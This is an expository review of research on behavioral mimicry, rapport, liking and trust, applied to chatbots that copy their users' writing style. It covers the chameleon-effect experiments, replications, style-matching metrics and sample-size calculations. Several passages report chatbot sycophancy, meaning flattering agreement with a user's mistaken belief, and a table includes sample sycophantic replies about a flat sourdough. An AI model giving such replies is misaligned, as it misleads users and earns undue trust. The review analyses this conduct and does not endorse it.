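# Behavioral mimicry, rapport and persuasion as a precedent for chatbots that mirror their users

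## What counts as mimicry, and what can a chatbot copy?

People in conversation tend to copy one another. When one leans forward or keeps saying "reckon", the other often does the same soon after. Psychologists call this behavioral mimicry, and they have run many experiments on whether people come to like, help or trust someone who copies them. Salespeople and negotiators have learned to do it on purpose. Similar questions now arise about chatbots because their replies often sound something like the user. These programs are built on large language models, systems trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it.

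Suppose a user types "ugh my sourdough came out flat again lol, pretty sure its the flour right??" and the real trouble is a weak starter, the fermented dough that makes the bread rise. A chatbot might reply, "ugh, prob not the flour tho lol. sounds like ur starter's weak, feed it twice a day til it doubles!!" Or it might reply, "The flour is probably not the cause. Your starter is more likely weak. Feed it twice a day until it doubles in size." Both replies give the same diagnosis and advice, but only the first copies the user's lower case, slang and doubled punctuation. People who build or use chatbots have reason to care whether that copying earns the first reply any extra trust, and whether it should.

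### Mimicry and its neighbors

Behavioral mimicry is one person copying another's posture, gestures, expressions or wording shortly after they occur, usually without intending to. *Cognitive mechanisms of being imitated* (Wicher, Farmer and Hamilton, 2023) gives a standard example. Anna leans forward, scratches her eyebrow and shifts her legs as she talks, and Bob soon does the same, probably without realizing it. Tanya Chartrand and John Bargh named the unintended kind the "chameleon effect" in 1999. Their experiments set the pattern for much of the later work, most of which is about how the mimicked person feels about the mimicker afterwards.

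In *Cognitive mechanisms for responding to mimicry from others*, Hale and Hamilton (2016) distinguish mimicry from similar behavior by the delay between one person's movement and the other's, and by the lack of intention. People who move at the same time are in synchrony, whether they make the same movement, like soldiers marching, or different movements that fit together in time, like a pair of dancers. If Anna holds out a plate and Bob responds by taking it, his action is complementary, because it follows hers but differs from it. If he copies her on purpose, as a pupil copies a tennis serve, Hale and Hamilton call it imitation. They use "mimicry" only for copying that is spontaneous and unconscious.

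That last distinction is hard to maintain in a laboratory. Experimenters cannot wait for Bob to start copying on his own, so they usually tell a confederate, someone who works for them and poses as an ordinary participant, to copy. In one study that Wicher and colleagues describe, the confederate copied after a four-second delay. By the strict definition this is imitation, but researchers still call it mimicry because Anna does not know about the instructions and they are measuring her reaction. Similar reasoning applies to software. Researchers can measure a user's reaction to a chatbot without settling the dispute over whether chatbots intend anything.

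Emotional contagion is the spread of a mood from one person to another. It often occurs alongside mimicry, and Hale and Hamilton mention it as a possible extension of the same process, though they leave it out of most of their review. Mimicry can also occur without contagion, as when Bob copies Anna's frown but feels none of her gloom. A chatbot that gives a gloomy reply to a gloomy message copies the expression of a mood, but a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether any feeling accompanies it.

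Agreement is the behavior most easily confused with mimicry. Wicher and colleagues note that some researchers reserve "imitation" for matching bodily movements, while others use it for copying of any kind, including preferences and values. If Anna says she likes jazz and Bob answers that he does too, she may well feel that he is copying her. They review both kinds of study but caution that nobody yet knows whether the different experiments involve the same mental processes. It is safer to treat agreement and mimicry separately. A chatbot can match a user's opinion by replying "I like jazz too", or it can disagree and still match the user's manner of writing, for example by replying "not my thing tbh" to someone who says "tbh" in every other message.

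### Rapport, liking, trust and persuasion

Loose accounts of this research tend to say that mimicry "works". It could work in several ways, and they do not always arrive together.

Rapport is the feeling that an interaction is smooth and well coordinated. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Liking is a favorable view of the other person. Rapport can occur without liking, as when a phone call with a bank clerk goes smoothly but leaves the caller with no feelings about the clerk. Trust is a willingness to rely on someone when being wrong about them would have bad consequences. Participants may report it on a rating scale or show it by letting the other party make a decision for them. Persuasion is a change in what someone believes or does.

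Hale and Hamilton's review describes several studies in which mimicry affected one outcome but not another. In two experiments, by van Swol in 2003 and by Drury and van Swol in 2005, participants rated mimickers as more persuasive but did not like them any better. Those ratings don't show that the mimickers changed anyone's mind, and Hale and Hamilton cite the 2003 experiment as a counterexample to the idea that mimickers win people over to their opinions. In a business negotiation that Maddux, Mullen and Galinsky staged in 2008, mimicry did not increase liking either, but the more time negotiators reported spending on it, the more their partners trusted them.

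Trust, unlike rapport and liking, can be mistaken in a fairly plain sense. The two sourdough replies contain the same advice and are equally reliable. If the user relies more on the slangy one, trust has risen without a matching rise in reliability, which is what "undue trust" means. A user who simply enjoys the slangy reply more has not made an error, because rapport has no similar standard to meet.

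### What there is to copy

Body movement is the classic subject of mimicry research, and it is the only thing people copy in conversation that a text chatbot cannot. Animated characters in virtual reality can copy it, and some experiments use them.

Most obviously, a chatbot can copy a user's exact words. If the user writes "couch", the chatbot may write "couch" where it would otherwise have written "sofa". Less obviously, it can copy how often the user uses function words, the small grammatical words such as "the", "I", "of" and "not". English has only about 400 of them, yet they make up more than half of everyday speech, and people choose them with little conscious thought. They account for much of what readers notice as style. A baker and a lawyer describing their day will share few nouns, but they may use "I" and "the" about equally often.

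Speakers can also pick up each other's sentence structure without repeating any of the words. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, gives the example of someone who has just heard "I gave you the book". That person becomes more likely to say "you sent your mother the letter", which has the same structure, than the equally correct "you sent the letter to your mother". All sixteen language models Eberstadt tested reused more of the grammar of the message they were answering than of an unrelated one.

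A chatbot can also copy a user's expressions of mood and the user's opinions. In writing, it can copy some features that have no real counterpart in posture or speech, such as capitalization, emoji and the number of exclamation marks.

Resemblance alone does not establish copying, though. Anyone who answers a question about a sourdough starter will write "starter". *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) therefore counted only nouns with at least one synonym, where the language resources allowed it, so that each use reflected some choice. Eberstadt similarly distinguishes convergence, a movement toward the other speaker, from alignment, the similarity that results. A long reply contains more grammatical structures than a short one, so it will overlap more with the preceding text even if the chatbot has not shifted toward the user.

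### Style mirroring and sycophancy

Style mirroring is when a chatbot copies how the user writes (tone, wording, sentence form, emoji), whatever it says about the content. Sycophancy is when a chatbot agrees with or flatters the user beyond what the facts or the merits support. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) defines sycophancy similarly, as a tendency to align with the user's preferences and expectations even when this makes the output incorrect or biased. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) adds uncritical validation and the suppression of dissent.

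The user with the flat sourdough wrongly thought the flour was to blame. A chatbot could reply in four ways.

| | Corrects the user | Agrees with the user |
|---|---|---|
| **User's register** | "ugh, prob not the flour tho lol. sounds like ur starter's weak" | "ugh yeah def the flour lol, good catch!!" |
| **Neutral register** | "The flour is probably not the cause. Your starter is more likely weak." | "Yes, the flour is almost certainly the cause. You have an excellent instinct for baking." |

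The replies in the top row mirror the user's style, and those in the right-hand column are sycophantic. The bottom-right reply is as sycophantic as any of the others, but its style is nothing like the user's.

At least one large developer treats matching a user's tone differently from matching a user's opinions. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks for a professional tone by default. The model should answer "Hello." with "Hello! How can I assist you today?" But it should answer "yooooooooo" with "Yo! What's up?", and OpenAI counts the formal greeting as a mistake there. A separate rule forbids sycophancy. The facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and the model may empathize with a user's view but should not change its stance just to agree. OpenAI revised the document in December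 2025 and August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

OpenAI's product decisions have been consistent with this. In April 2025 it withdrew a GPT-4o update that it described in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* as "overly flattering or agreeable". In January 2026 it announced that GPT-5.2 Instant had become better at adapting its tone to the context.

Mood doesn't fit neatly into either of the two. In one example in the 2025 Model Spec, a user confesses romantic feelings for the assistant. A reply that returns the feelings breaks the rules, partly because it mirrors the user's emotion. The reply matches the user's tone, but it also makes a claim about the relationship, which is false if the chatbot has no such feelings.

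The distinction between agreement and mimicry determines what an experiment can show. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a chatbot instructed to support the user's views with one instructed to stay impartial. Both had the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, so the experiments tested agreement but not mirroring. Brandt and Wang (2025) tested mirroring in *The Adaptation Paradox*. They had 162 American adults chat for ten minutes with a companion chatbot whose style either stayed fixed or adapted to the user at every turn, and they measured rapport, trust and satisfaction separately. People might enjoy agreement and find mimicry grating, or the other way around, and neither study could show this on its own.

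Some studies put copying and agreement in the same category. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) sorted chatbot messages by type and counted "reflective summary", restating what the user has just said, as a form of sycophancy. It made up 36.3% of chatbot messages. But people can restate something without endorsing it, as therapists and waiters do to check that they have understood. A high sycophancy figure that includes such messages may reflect a good deal of copying as well as agreement.

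### A score for matching style

The usual measure of similarity in function words is language style matching, or LSM. A program first counts the words in nine categories: personal pronouns, impersonal pronouns, articles, conjunctions, prepositions, auxiliary verbs, common adverbs, negations and quantifiers. It turns each count into a percentage of all the words that speaker used. For any one category, if the two speakers' percentages are *a* and *b*, the score is

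$$\mathrm{LSM} = 1 - \frac{|a-b|}{a+b+0.0001}$$

The 0.0001 prevents division by zero. The overall score is the average over the nine categories and ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical rates.

If articles make up 6% of a user's words and 8% of a chatbot's, the difference is 2 and the sum is 14, so the score for articles is 1 − 2/14.0001, or 0.857. If personal pronouns make up 18% of the user's words and 9% of the chatbot's, the score is 1 − 9/27.0001, or 0.667. The mean of those two scores is 0.762. A full calculation would score the other seven categories the same way and average all nine.

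Apart from the effect of that tiny constant, the score depends only on the ratio between the two speakers' rates. If one speaker uses a category twice as often as the other, the score is 0.667, whether the figures are 18% and 9% or 2% and 1%. If one uses it three times as often, the score is still 0.5. A score of 0.76 is therefore less impressive than it may look.

The measure also ignores context, meaning and differences between words in the same category. The linguist Mark Liberman noted in Language Log's *Little words* that "we" and "you" fall into the same category, as do "over" and "on", so swapping one for the other does not change the score. "I think the plan is good" and "I think the plan is awful" match perfectly because they have identical rates of function words. An LSM score is therefore not evidence for or against sycophancy.

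A high score also does not show that anyone copied anyone. The study that Liberman was discussing scored 40 speed dates. Among pairs above the median, 33.3% wanted to see each other again, against 9.1% of the rest. *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking* raises the possibility that the successful pairs were already similar before they sat down, rather than becoming similar as they talked. A chatbot could likewise score high with a particular user because it already happens to write the way that user does. LSM also does not show whether a chatbot moved toward its user or the user moved toward the chatbot, because |*a* − *b*| is the same whichever speaker comes first.

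Blevins used a different measure for this reason. It is the probability that a reply contains a feature when the previous message did, minus the overall probability that a reply contains it. If 50% of a chatbot's replies contain a negation, but 65% of its replies to messages with a negation do, the score is 0.15. Calculating the score separately for the user and the chatbot shows which converges more on the other. In real ChatGPT conversations, the chatbot converged on its users' function words and nouns more than the users converged on the chatbot's.

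## What did the chameleon-effect experiments find, and what might explain them?

Researchers noticed a link between copying and rapport in therapy sessions and classrooms long before anyone tested it properly. In 1964 Albert Scheflen described how people in a group adopt one another's postures, which he read as a sign that they shared a viewpoint. LaFrance (1976) observed college seminars and found that students reported more involvement the more closely their postures matched the teacher's.

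These findings were correlations, and *The Chameleon Effect* (Chartrand and Bargh, 1999) listed the questions they left open. Nobody knew how often two people would sit alike by chance, and a statistical test published in 1988 had found no more matching than chance would produce. People may also act alike because they are responding to the same conditions, as when everyone in a hot room starts fanning themselves. And among strangers who merely shared a waiting room, LaFrance and a colleague found that more similar postures went with less rapport.

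In one of a few earlier experiments, in 1969, James Dabbs had a confederate play an interviewee in front of two interviewers and copy the gestures of only one of them. As Chartrand and Bargh summarize it, the copied interviewer liked the confederate no better than the other interviewer did, but thought he was better informed and had sounder ideas. Both interviewers had heard the same answers, so the difference seems to have come from the copying rather than from what the confederate said. For a second experiment, Dabbs trained some participants as confederates ten minutes before the start and told them either to copy their partner or to do the opposite. The effect of copying was unclear, though doing the opposite sometimes seemed to have a negative effect.

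Interviewers and interviewees usually want something from each other, which might change how they react, so Chartrand and Bargh wanted a setting where neither person needed anything from the other.

### Three experiments with photographs

The first experiment tested whether strangers copy each other when neither has a reason to. The experimenters told students at New York University that some psychologists needed help choosing photographs for a personality test. Each student spent about ten minutes taking turns describing magazine photographs with another "student", then did the same with a second partner. Both partners were confederates with memorized scripts. One rubbed their face throughout and the other shook a foot. Only one of them smiled. The camera showed only the participant, so the coders who later counted movements could not tell which confederate was in the room.

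The 35 students in the final sample smiled 1.03 times a minute with the smiling confederate and 0.36 times with the other. The mannerisms are better evidence of mimicry, since people return smiles for many reasons (although the confederates were told never to smile directly at anyone). Students rubbed their faces significantly more with the face-rubber. They also shook a foot more with the foot-shaker, but this difference fell just short of the usual standard (p = .06, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6 times in 100; psychologists usually want fewer than 5).

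The amount of copying was small. Students performed the unsmiling confederate's mannerism 0.56 times a minute with that confederate and 0.40 times a minute with the other partner. Over ten minutes, that is between five and six rubs or shakes instead of four.

The two coders also often disagreed about what counted as face rubbing. Their counts correlated at only .50 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with .68 for foot shaking and .89 for smiling. Chartrand and Bargh attribute this to the other reasons people touch their faces, such as scratching an itch or playing with an earring. Since the coders did not know which confederate was present, their disagreements probably made the mimicry harder to detect rather than creating a false appearance of it. In interviews afterwards, none of the 35 students mentioned noticing the face rubbing or the foot shaking.

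Experiment 2 tested how mimicry affects the person being mimicked. Another 72 students described photographs with a confederate for 15 minutes. With 37 of them, she mirrored the student's posture, movements and mannerisms. With the other 35, she sat in a relaxed, neutral position, with both feet on the floor and her hands on the photographs or in her lap. She avoided eye contact and kept a neutral face with everyone. The students then answered ten questions, but only two mattered: how likable the other participant was, and how smoothly the interaction had gone.

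On a 9-point scale, the copied students gave the confederate an average of 6.62 for likability, and the others gave her 5.91 (p = .02). For smoothness, the averages were 6.76 and 6.02 (p = .05). The gap in liking is a little over half a standard deviation, which means that a randomly chosen copied student would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen uncopied one roughly 65 times in 100. Only one of the 37 copied students noticed a shared mannerism. She saw that she and the confederate were both crossing their legs, and said that it "seemed normal".

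The confederates had to know whom they were copying, so they might have been warmer to those students without meaning to. To check, Chartrand and Bargh taped 22 sessions, 11 with copying and 11 without, and asked two judges who did not know the hypothesis to rate the confederate's eye contact, smiling, friendliness and apparent liking for the student. The ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. If anything, the confederates smiled slightly less when they were copying.

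This rules out gross favoritism but not much else. Eleven sessions of each kind are too few to detect any but a large difference. Every copying session scored exactly 3.00 on the 6-point friendliness scale, so that measure could hardly have detected anything. The judges also didn't rate how lively the confederate was. A confederate who copies has to move whenever the student moves, while one who holds a neutral pose stays fairly still, and students may simply have preferred the livelier partner. Chartrand and Bargh foresaw this problem and told the confederates to look relaxed in both conditions, but a person can look relaxed without moving.

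Casasanto, Casasanto and colleagues (2020) raise a more basic objection to this kind of comparison in *The Reverse Chameleon Effect*. If people copy each other all the time, someone told not to copy is behaving strangely. The 0.71-point gap in liking could then arise partly because copying increased liking and partly because its absence reduced liking, and Experiment 2 cannot separate the two effects. If most of the gap came from the absence of copying, a chatbot with a neutral style might not be liked any less for it, provided that its users never expected it to copy them.

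In Experiment 3, Chartrand and Bargh looked at which people copy most. This time the confederate both rubbed her face and shook her foot, and 50 students filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Those who scored high on perspective taking, the habit of imagining how things look to someone else, rubbed their faces 1.30 times a minute and shook a foot 0.40 times. The rates for low scorers were 0.85 and 0.29 (p = .05 for the two mannerisms together). Scores for sympathy with other people's misfortunes made no difference. Chartrand and Bargh conclude that paying attention to people matters more for copying than feeling for them. But every student met the same fidgeting confederate, with no calmer one for comparison, so perspective takers may just fidget more in any company.

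### Why people copy

Chartrand and Bargh explain the copying by what they call the perception-behavior link, in which seeing someone do something makes the viewer more likely to do it too. The idea goes back to William James, who held in 1890 that merely thinking of an action creates a tendency to perform it. In the modern version, the mind uses overlapping representations to recognize an action and to carry it out. Watching someone shake a foot activates the representation of foot shaking, which makes the viewer more likely to shake their own.

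Some of the support comes from a 1997 experiment by Müsseler and Hommel. Participants pressed left and right arrow keys in a practiced sequence, and an extra arrow flashed up during a keypress. They misidentified this arrow more often when it matched the key they were pressing, as one would expect if seeing and doing used the same representation and could not both use it at once. Chartrand and Bargh also rely on Bargh's earlier studies, in which reading certain words seemed to change people's behavior. In one, students walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. That study later became a well-known replication failure, so the arrow-key experiment is better evidence.

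Chartrand and Bargh describe the link as passive, meaning it needs no goal. Their participants copied the unsmiling confederate, who gave them little reason to seek her friendship, and showed no sign of copying the smiling one more. But in *Using nonconscious behavioral mimicry to create affiliation and rapport*, Lakin and Chartrand later found that people who wanted to get on with someone copied more, still without noticing. People who had just tried and failed to make a connection also copied more than those who had not failed. A wish to be liked therefore increases copying, though it may not be necessary for it.

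None of this explains why people would enjoy being copied. Chartrand and Bargh call the chameleon effect a kind of "social glue", but that describes what copying does for people, not how it works. The mimicked person's reaction is what matters for chatbots, whatever makes a language model copy its user.

### Why being copied might please

Hale and Hamilton set out three possible accounts and call all of them "highly speculative".

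According to the *self-other overlap* account, being copied blurs the line between oneself and others, so the mimicked person sees other people as more "like me" and treats them better. This would explain why people who did no copying can also benefit. In one of the experiments Hale and Hamilton review, participants whom an experimenter had copied were more willing to help a different experimenter. The account is hard to reconcile with a 2014 study by Hogeveen and colleagues, in which mimicry did not increase overlap on the questionnaire researchers usually use to measure it.

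The *contingency* account doesn't depend on resemblance at all. People like it when their actions reliably get a response, and copying is one sort of response. Infants show something like this. A noisy toy that would normally upset them can please them if they control it themselves. Learning researchers measure contingency as the difference between two probabilities:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{response} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{response} \mid \text{no action})$$

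Δ*P* is 1 if Bob moves every time Anna does and never otherwise, and 0 if he moves just as often whether she does or not. Tapping his foot when she scratches her nose counts the same as scratching his own nose.

In *Is It What You Do, or When You Do It?*, Catmur and Heyes (2013) give a further reason to take contingency seriously, which is that resemblance is hard to detect. If Anna touches her face and Bob then touches his, she has to match a movement she felt but couldn't see with one she sees but can't feel. No theory explains well how people do that. Noticing that one event follows another takes only the simple learning that many animals share.

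The third account is *ease of prediction*, which Hale and Hamilton call the similarity model. The brain constantly predicts what it is about to sense, and correct predictions are rewarding. Anna has just leaned forward, so she can easily predict another person doing the same. A different action may be just as easy to predict if she knows it well, such as someone taking a mug she is holding out. This account also explains why copying might not work when it comes from someone who would not normally do it, because the copying is then unexpected. It is less clear why a correct prediction should make anyone help a third person.

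### Hands, joysticks and a virtual shopper

In ordinary conversation, a person who copies another is responsive, similar and predictable all at once, so researchers have had to build rather artificial situations to test these explanations separately.

Catmur and Heyes showed participants pictures of a hand and a foot on a screen. Participants lifted their own hand or foot 400 times, in any order they liked. For some participants, each lift made the matching picture lift. For others, it made the opposite picture lift, so that lifting a hand raised the foot. Independently of this, the pictures moved either every time or only half the time.

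The 70 participants in the analysis enjoyed the task more when the pictures always responded, and they reported feeling closer to another person. All four people who booked a follow-up session but missed it had been given the unreliable pictures. Similarity did not help, and participants enjoyed the task slightly less when the picture matched what they had done.

This is weaker evidence for contingency than it seems. The "other person" in the closeness question was whoever the participant was closest to in life, since there was no imitator to feel close to. The closeness effect also came from the participants with mismatched pictures, who averaged 5.06 out of 7 with reliable pictures and 4.06 with unreliable ones. With matching pictures, the averages were 4.74 and 4.76. The result on helping depends on those four absentees.

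The comparison is also flawed. Majdandžić, Rauchbauer and colleagues point out in *How imitation moves* that nothing moved on half the trials in the unreliable condition, so that condition may simply have been duller. The pictures also never moved on their own, so Δ*P* in that condition was 0.5 rather than 0, which means Catmur and Heyes compared a very responsive screen with a fairly responsive one.

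In *Contingency and Contiguity of Imitative Behaviour affect Social Affiliation*, Dignath, Lotze-Hermes and colleagues tested how matching movements affect liking. Participants moved a slide controller up and down or from side to side, and watched videos of people doing the same. When the person in the video always made the same movement as the participant, liking averaged 5.23 on a 9-point scale. It fell to 4.59 when they matched three times in four, and to 4.36 when they matched half the time. The pattern held whether participants moved before or after the person in the video, so the pleasure of making something happen cannot fully explain it. In a second experiment, the rate of matching stayed the same and only the delay changed. Liking fell from 5.04 with no added delay to 4.82 at 0.8 seconds and 4.47 at 3 seconds. Dignath and colleagues acknowledge that the first experiment cannot separate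 contingency from similarity, because the more reliable partner was also the more similar one. The second shows that promptness matters even when similarity stays the same.

Majdandžić and colleagues made a more serious attempt to separate the two. On each turn, their participants chose whether to push a joystick left, push it right or leave it alone. They then saw what one of two other players had done, supposedly over a live webcam but actually in a recording. One player moved half the time regardless of what the participant did, which makes Δ*P* 0. The other moved on 80% of the turns when the participant moved and stayed still on 80% of the turns when the participant stayed still, which makes Δ*P* about 0.6. For half the participants, this responsive player also pushed in the same direction, as in a mirror, 80% of the time when both moved. For the rest, the direction was random.

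Mirroring had several effects, but responsiveness alone, meaning good timing with random direction, had no measurable effect. In the first experiment, participants guessed the number of letters on a screen after seeing the other players' guesses. Their guesses were on average 50.7 away from the mirroring player's and 77.3 away from the unresponsive player's. When they had to divide money unequally, 69% favored the mirroring player. In the second experiment, 72% favored the mirroring player when dividing painful electric shocks. The figures for the player with good timing but random direction were 52% and 53%, close to chance.

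The number-guessing result is particularly relevant to chatbots because the guesses were about a matter of fact, and participants had no reason to infer from the mirroring player's joystick that the player was good at counting letters. But each person made only one guess, and the effect was only just significant (p = .042). The evidence on favoritism is also weaker than the percentages make it look. The difference between the mirroring and timing-only groups was not significant in either experiment, and became significant only when Majdandžić and colleagues pooled the two.

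The results also fit ease of prediction as well as they fit similarity, because the player with random direction was prompt but unpredictable. The design lacked a player who reliably pushed the opposite way with perfect timing, and who would therefore have been predictable without being similar.

Casasanto and colleagues came close to supplying one. If Anna tilts her head to her right, Bob, sitting opposite, can copy her in two ways. He can tilt mirror-wise, to his left, so that both heads lean toward the same wall. Or he can tilt anatomically, to his right, using the same muscles as Anna but leaning toward the opposite wall. In both cases, his movement depends equally reliably on hers.

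In their experiment, 117 Dutch speakers put on virtual-reality headsets and explained groceries such as ketchup and cat food to a virtual man called VIRTUO, who said he was trying to learn about the human world. He either copied their head movements after two seconds, as a mirror image or anatomically (his left for their left), or replayed the previous participant's head movements. Because a computer produced the movements in all three conditions, no human actor had to suppress a habit of mimicry or could favor some participants over others. Participants then rated how likable, friendly, funny, attractive and intelligent he was. None of them reported noticing that he had copied them.

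They rated him clearly higher when he copied mirror-wise than when he copied anatomically (p = .005). They also rated him lower when he copied anatomically than when he didn't copy at all (p = .04). Mirror-wise copying earned higher ratings than no copying, but the difference wasn't significant in the planned test (p = .20). Casasanto and colleagues then got p = .056 and p = .025 for this comparison, but from analyses they chose after seeing the data, which makes these results weaker evidence. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that the direction of copying matters, but only weak evidence that mirror-wise copying is better than no copying.

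Contingency alone cannot explain this, since VIRTUO was equally responsive in both copying conditions. The result also counts against one version of the overlap account, in which Majdandžić and colleagues suggest that people like being copied because the two people's movement programs match. If so, participants should have liked anatomical copying more, because it uses the same muscles, but they liked it less. The mirroring player with the joystick also moved mirror-wise, so a match in what participants *saw* would explain both studies.

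Evidence is mixed for a looser version of the overlap explanation, in which people simply see someone who copies them as similar to themselves. In two experiments, with 159 and 144 participants, Bretter and colleagues found that perceived similarity statistically accounted for mimicry's effect on likability. But Majdandžić's participants felt more connected to the mirroring player without rating that player as more similar to themselves.

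Casasanto and colleagues favor two other explanations. One is that people are used to being copied as if in a mirror, so they find this kind of copying easier to process. This is close to the ease-of-prediction explanation. The other is that mirroring shows a readiness to cooperate. If two people sit facing each other and one reaches right for a jar, the other has to reach left to help. The joystick results do not support this idea, because participants in that experiment rated the mirroring player as no more cooperative than the unresponsive one.

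Ease of prediction is the explanation that best fits this evidence, but mostly because experiments designed to test other explanations didn't rule it out. People probably do like responsiveness and promptness, but these don't seem to be enough to explain the effect. Each finding comes from a single study with a modest sample, and whether mimicry reliably increases liking at all is a separate question.

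### What the accounts predict for text

Text chat involves no bodily movements, so the difference between mirror-wise and anatomical copying doesn't arise. Nor does the puzzle of how people could detect a resemblance between a movement they feel and one they see. The user's message and the chatbot's reply are both writing on the same screen, so anyone can compare them. That should make copying easier to register, but also easier to recognize as copying, which the user may not like.

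If contingency is what pleases people, a chatbot gets most of the benefit without copying anything. It answers every message, usually within seconds, and rarely writes unprompted, so Δ*P* is close to 1. The user with the flat sourdough should like the neutral reply about as much as the slangy one. Speed and relevance should matter more than style, and users should like a chatbot less if it is slow or gives canned answers, even if it matches their punctuation well.

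If self-other overlap explains the effect, users should respond better to the slangy reply. The version based on muscles doesn't apply to text, but the looser version implies that a chatbot which writes like the user will seem more like the user. It should not matter whether the chatbot adapted or already wrote that way. Some of the goodwill should also spread to other people, or perhaps to the next chatbot. All of this assumes that users can see software as "like me", and some may not.

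If mimicry works by making a partner easier to predict, the effect of a chatbot's mirroring depends on what the user expects. Familiar wording is easier to read, which is a reason to say "couch" to someone who says "couch". But people have read a great deal of plain, correctly spelled prose, and may find it easier to follow than an imitation of their own typing. They might not notice doubled exclamation marks in a companion app but find them jarring in a message from a bank.

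An experiment could separate the three explanations using people who sometimes write casually and sometimes formally. One chatbot would match the user's style message by message, another would always write casually, and a third would always use the opposite style from the user. If contingency explains the effect, the reversing chatbot should do as well as the matching one. If overlap explains it, the always-casual chatbot should do as well as the matching one whenever the user writes casually. If ease of prediction explains it, the reversing chatbot should do badly at first and become more popular as users learn its rule.

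## Does being mimicked reliably make people like the mimicker?

The chameleon-effect experiments supported the claims that people copy whoever they are with and that people like someone more for copying them. Either claim could be true without the other, and the evidence for the first is stronger.

### Do people copy each other?

In *Replication of the Chameleon Effect (Chartrand & Bargh, 1999, Study 1)*, Förster, Felser and Röseler repeated the experiment with the face-rubbing and foot-shaking confederates. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, and began testing people in November 2022. Students in the original study had copied smiles and face rubbing, and possibly foot shaking, but participants in the replication copied only the smiles.

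Förster calls this a partial success and acknowledges limitations in how he ran the study. Of the three behaviors, smiles are the weakest evidence of mimicry. But the original difference in mannerisms was so small that a replication could easily miss it.

In *How video calls affect mimicry and trust during interactions*, Diana, Juárez-Mora and colleagues (2023) had confederates yawn, scratch, bite their lip and touch their face in front of participants. The 20 participants in the final sample copied yawning and scratching more than lip-biting and face-touching. They also copied a live partner, whether in the room or on a video call, more than a recorded one.

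People also differ in how much they mimic others. For *Disentangling the Sources of Mimicry*, Wicher and colleagues observed 139 people, each paired with several partners, to separate a person's general tendency to mimic from the effects of a particular partner. They conclude that both matter, and that confederates may therefore find some participants easier to copy than others. That complicates experiments on whether being mimicked makes people like the mimicker.

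### Ten studies of liking

Hale and Hamilton's 2016 review listed ten studies that had measured liking for a mimicker, and only five showed a direct effect. Those five included several experiments with human confederates, much like the one from 1999. In another experiment, mimicry increased liking among people who had chosen to benefit others in a game, but not among those who had played for themselves. The true success rate is probably lower than five in ten, because researchers often leave null results unpublished and the review could not count those.

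Later face-to-face studies have not settled whether mimicry increases liking. In *The affiliative consequences of same-race and cross-race mimicry*, Majka, White and colleagues (2020) asked participants to write about either a neutral topic or being socially excluded. Each participant then had a short conversation with a confederate of the same or a different race, who either mimicked them or didn't. The effect of mimicry depended on the confederate's race only among participants who had written about the neutral topic. Majka and colleagues say they could not conclusively replicate the effect of mimicry on liking.

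In *Experiences of mimicry in eating disorders*, participants rated the confederate as less likable, on average, if the confederate had copied them. The paper reports a p-value of .034, but the test statistic, F(1,114) = 3.40, corresponds to about .07 on the usual two-sided test, so this is weak evidence that mimicry reduces liking.

The effects in the successful studies fall between medium and large by the usual convention, although Hale and Hamilton describe them as small. They give an eta squared near 0.1, meaning that mimicry accounts for about a tenth of the variation in ratings. For two equal groups, this converts to a *d* (the gap between the group averages divided by the standard deviation) of about 0.67. Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

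The reported effects may well be exaggerated, though. With about 36 people in each group, as in the 1999 study, a difference between groups has to reach roughly *d* = 0.47 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is smaller than that, every significant result from a study of this size will overestimate it.

### How many participants would it take?

The 1999 experiment found a *d* of about 0.56 for liking. The number of people a study needs in each group is approximately

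$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which is an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the effect is real. For *d* = 0.56, this gives 50 people per group, or 51 with a correction for estimating the standard deviation from the data.

Since first reports tend to overestimate, it is prudent to plan for a smaller effect. Halving *d* quadruples the number needed.

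| True effect (*d*) | People needed per group for 80% power | Chance of a significant result with the 1999 groups (37 and 35) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 51 | about 65% |
| 0.40 | 100 | about 38% |
| 0.28 | 200 | about 21% |

Few researchers have used groups this large. *Examining the Impact of Control Condition Design in Mimicry–Liking Link Research* (Trzmielewska, Duras and colleagues, 2024) lists sample sizes for 18 experiments on how being mimicked affects liking. The median is 74 people, or about 37 per group, almost exactly the size of the 1999 study. Seven experiments had at least the 102 people needed to detect the original effect reliably, but some of those split them among more than two conditions. The largest had 215 people, well short of 400.

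Even if mimicry does increase liking, some studies should therefore succeed and others fail, so a single small null result is weak evidence against the effect. But if the true effect were half the original, only about two in ten studies of the usual size should succeed, and Hale and Hamilton counted five. Either the effect is larger than that, some failures are missing from the count, or some of the successes are false positives.

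Experiments in which every participant meets both a mimicker and a non-mimicker need fewer people, because each person serves as their own comparison. Most of these have used virtual characters.

### Mimicry by virtual characters

Confederates might be warmer to the people they copy. Virtual characters avoid this problem because a program can make a character copy a participant's head movements after a fixed delay and keep everything else the same.

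In *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, Hale and Hamilton (2016) report two such experiments. In the first, participants took turns describing photographs with two avatars. One avatar copied their head and torso movements after a delay of one or three seconds, and the other made natural movements recorded in advance. The researchers excluded 12 people who noticed the copying. The remaining 50 felt more rapport with the avatar that copied them (p = .02), and the length of the delay made no significant difference.

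Hale and Hamilton also collected seven other ratings, including trust, similarity and the smoothness of the conversation, and mimicry affected none of them. With eight independent measures, the chance that at least one would reach significance by luck is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The ratings were probably related, which would make the real figure lower, but the rapport result would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. They also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It favored an effect on rapport by about three to one, which they describe as weak evidence.

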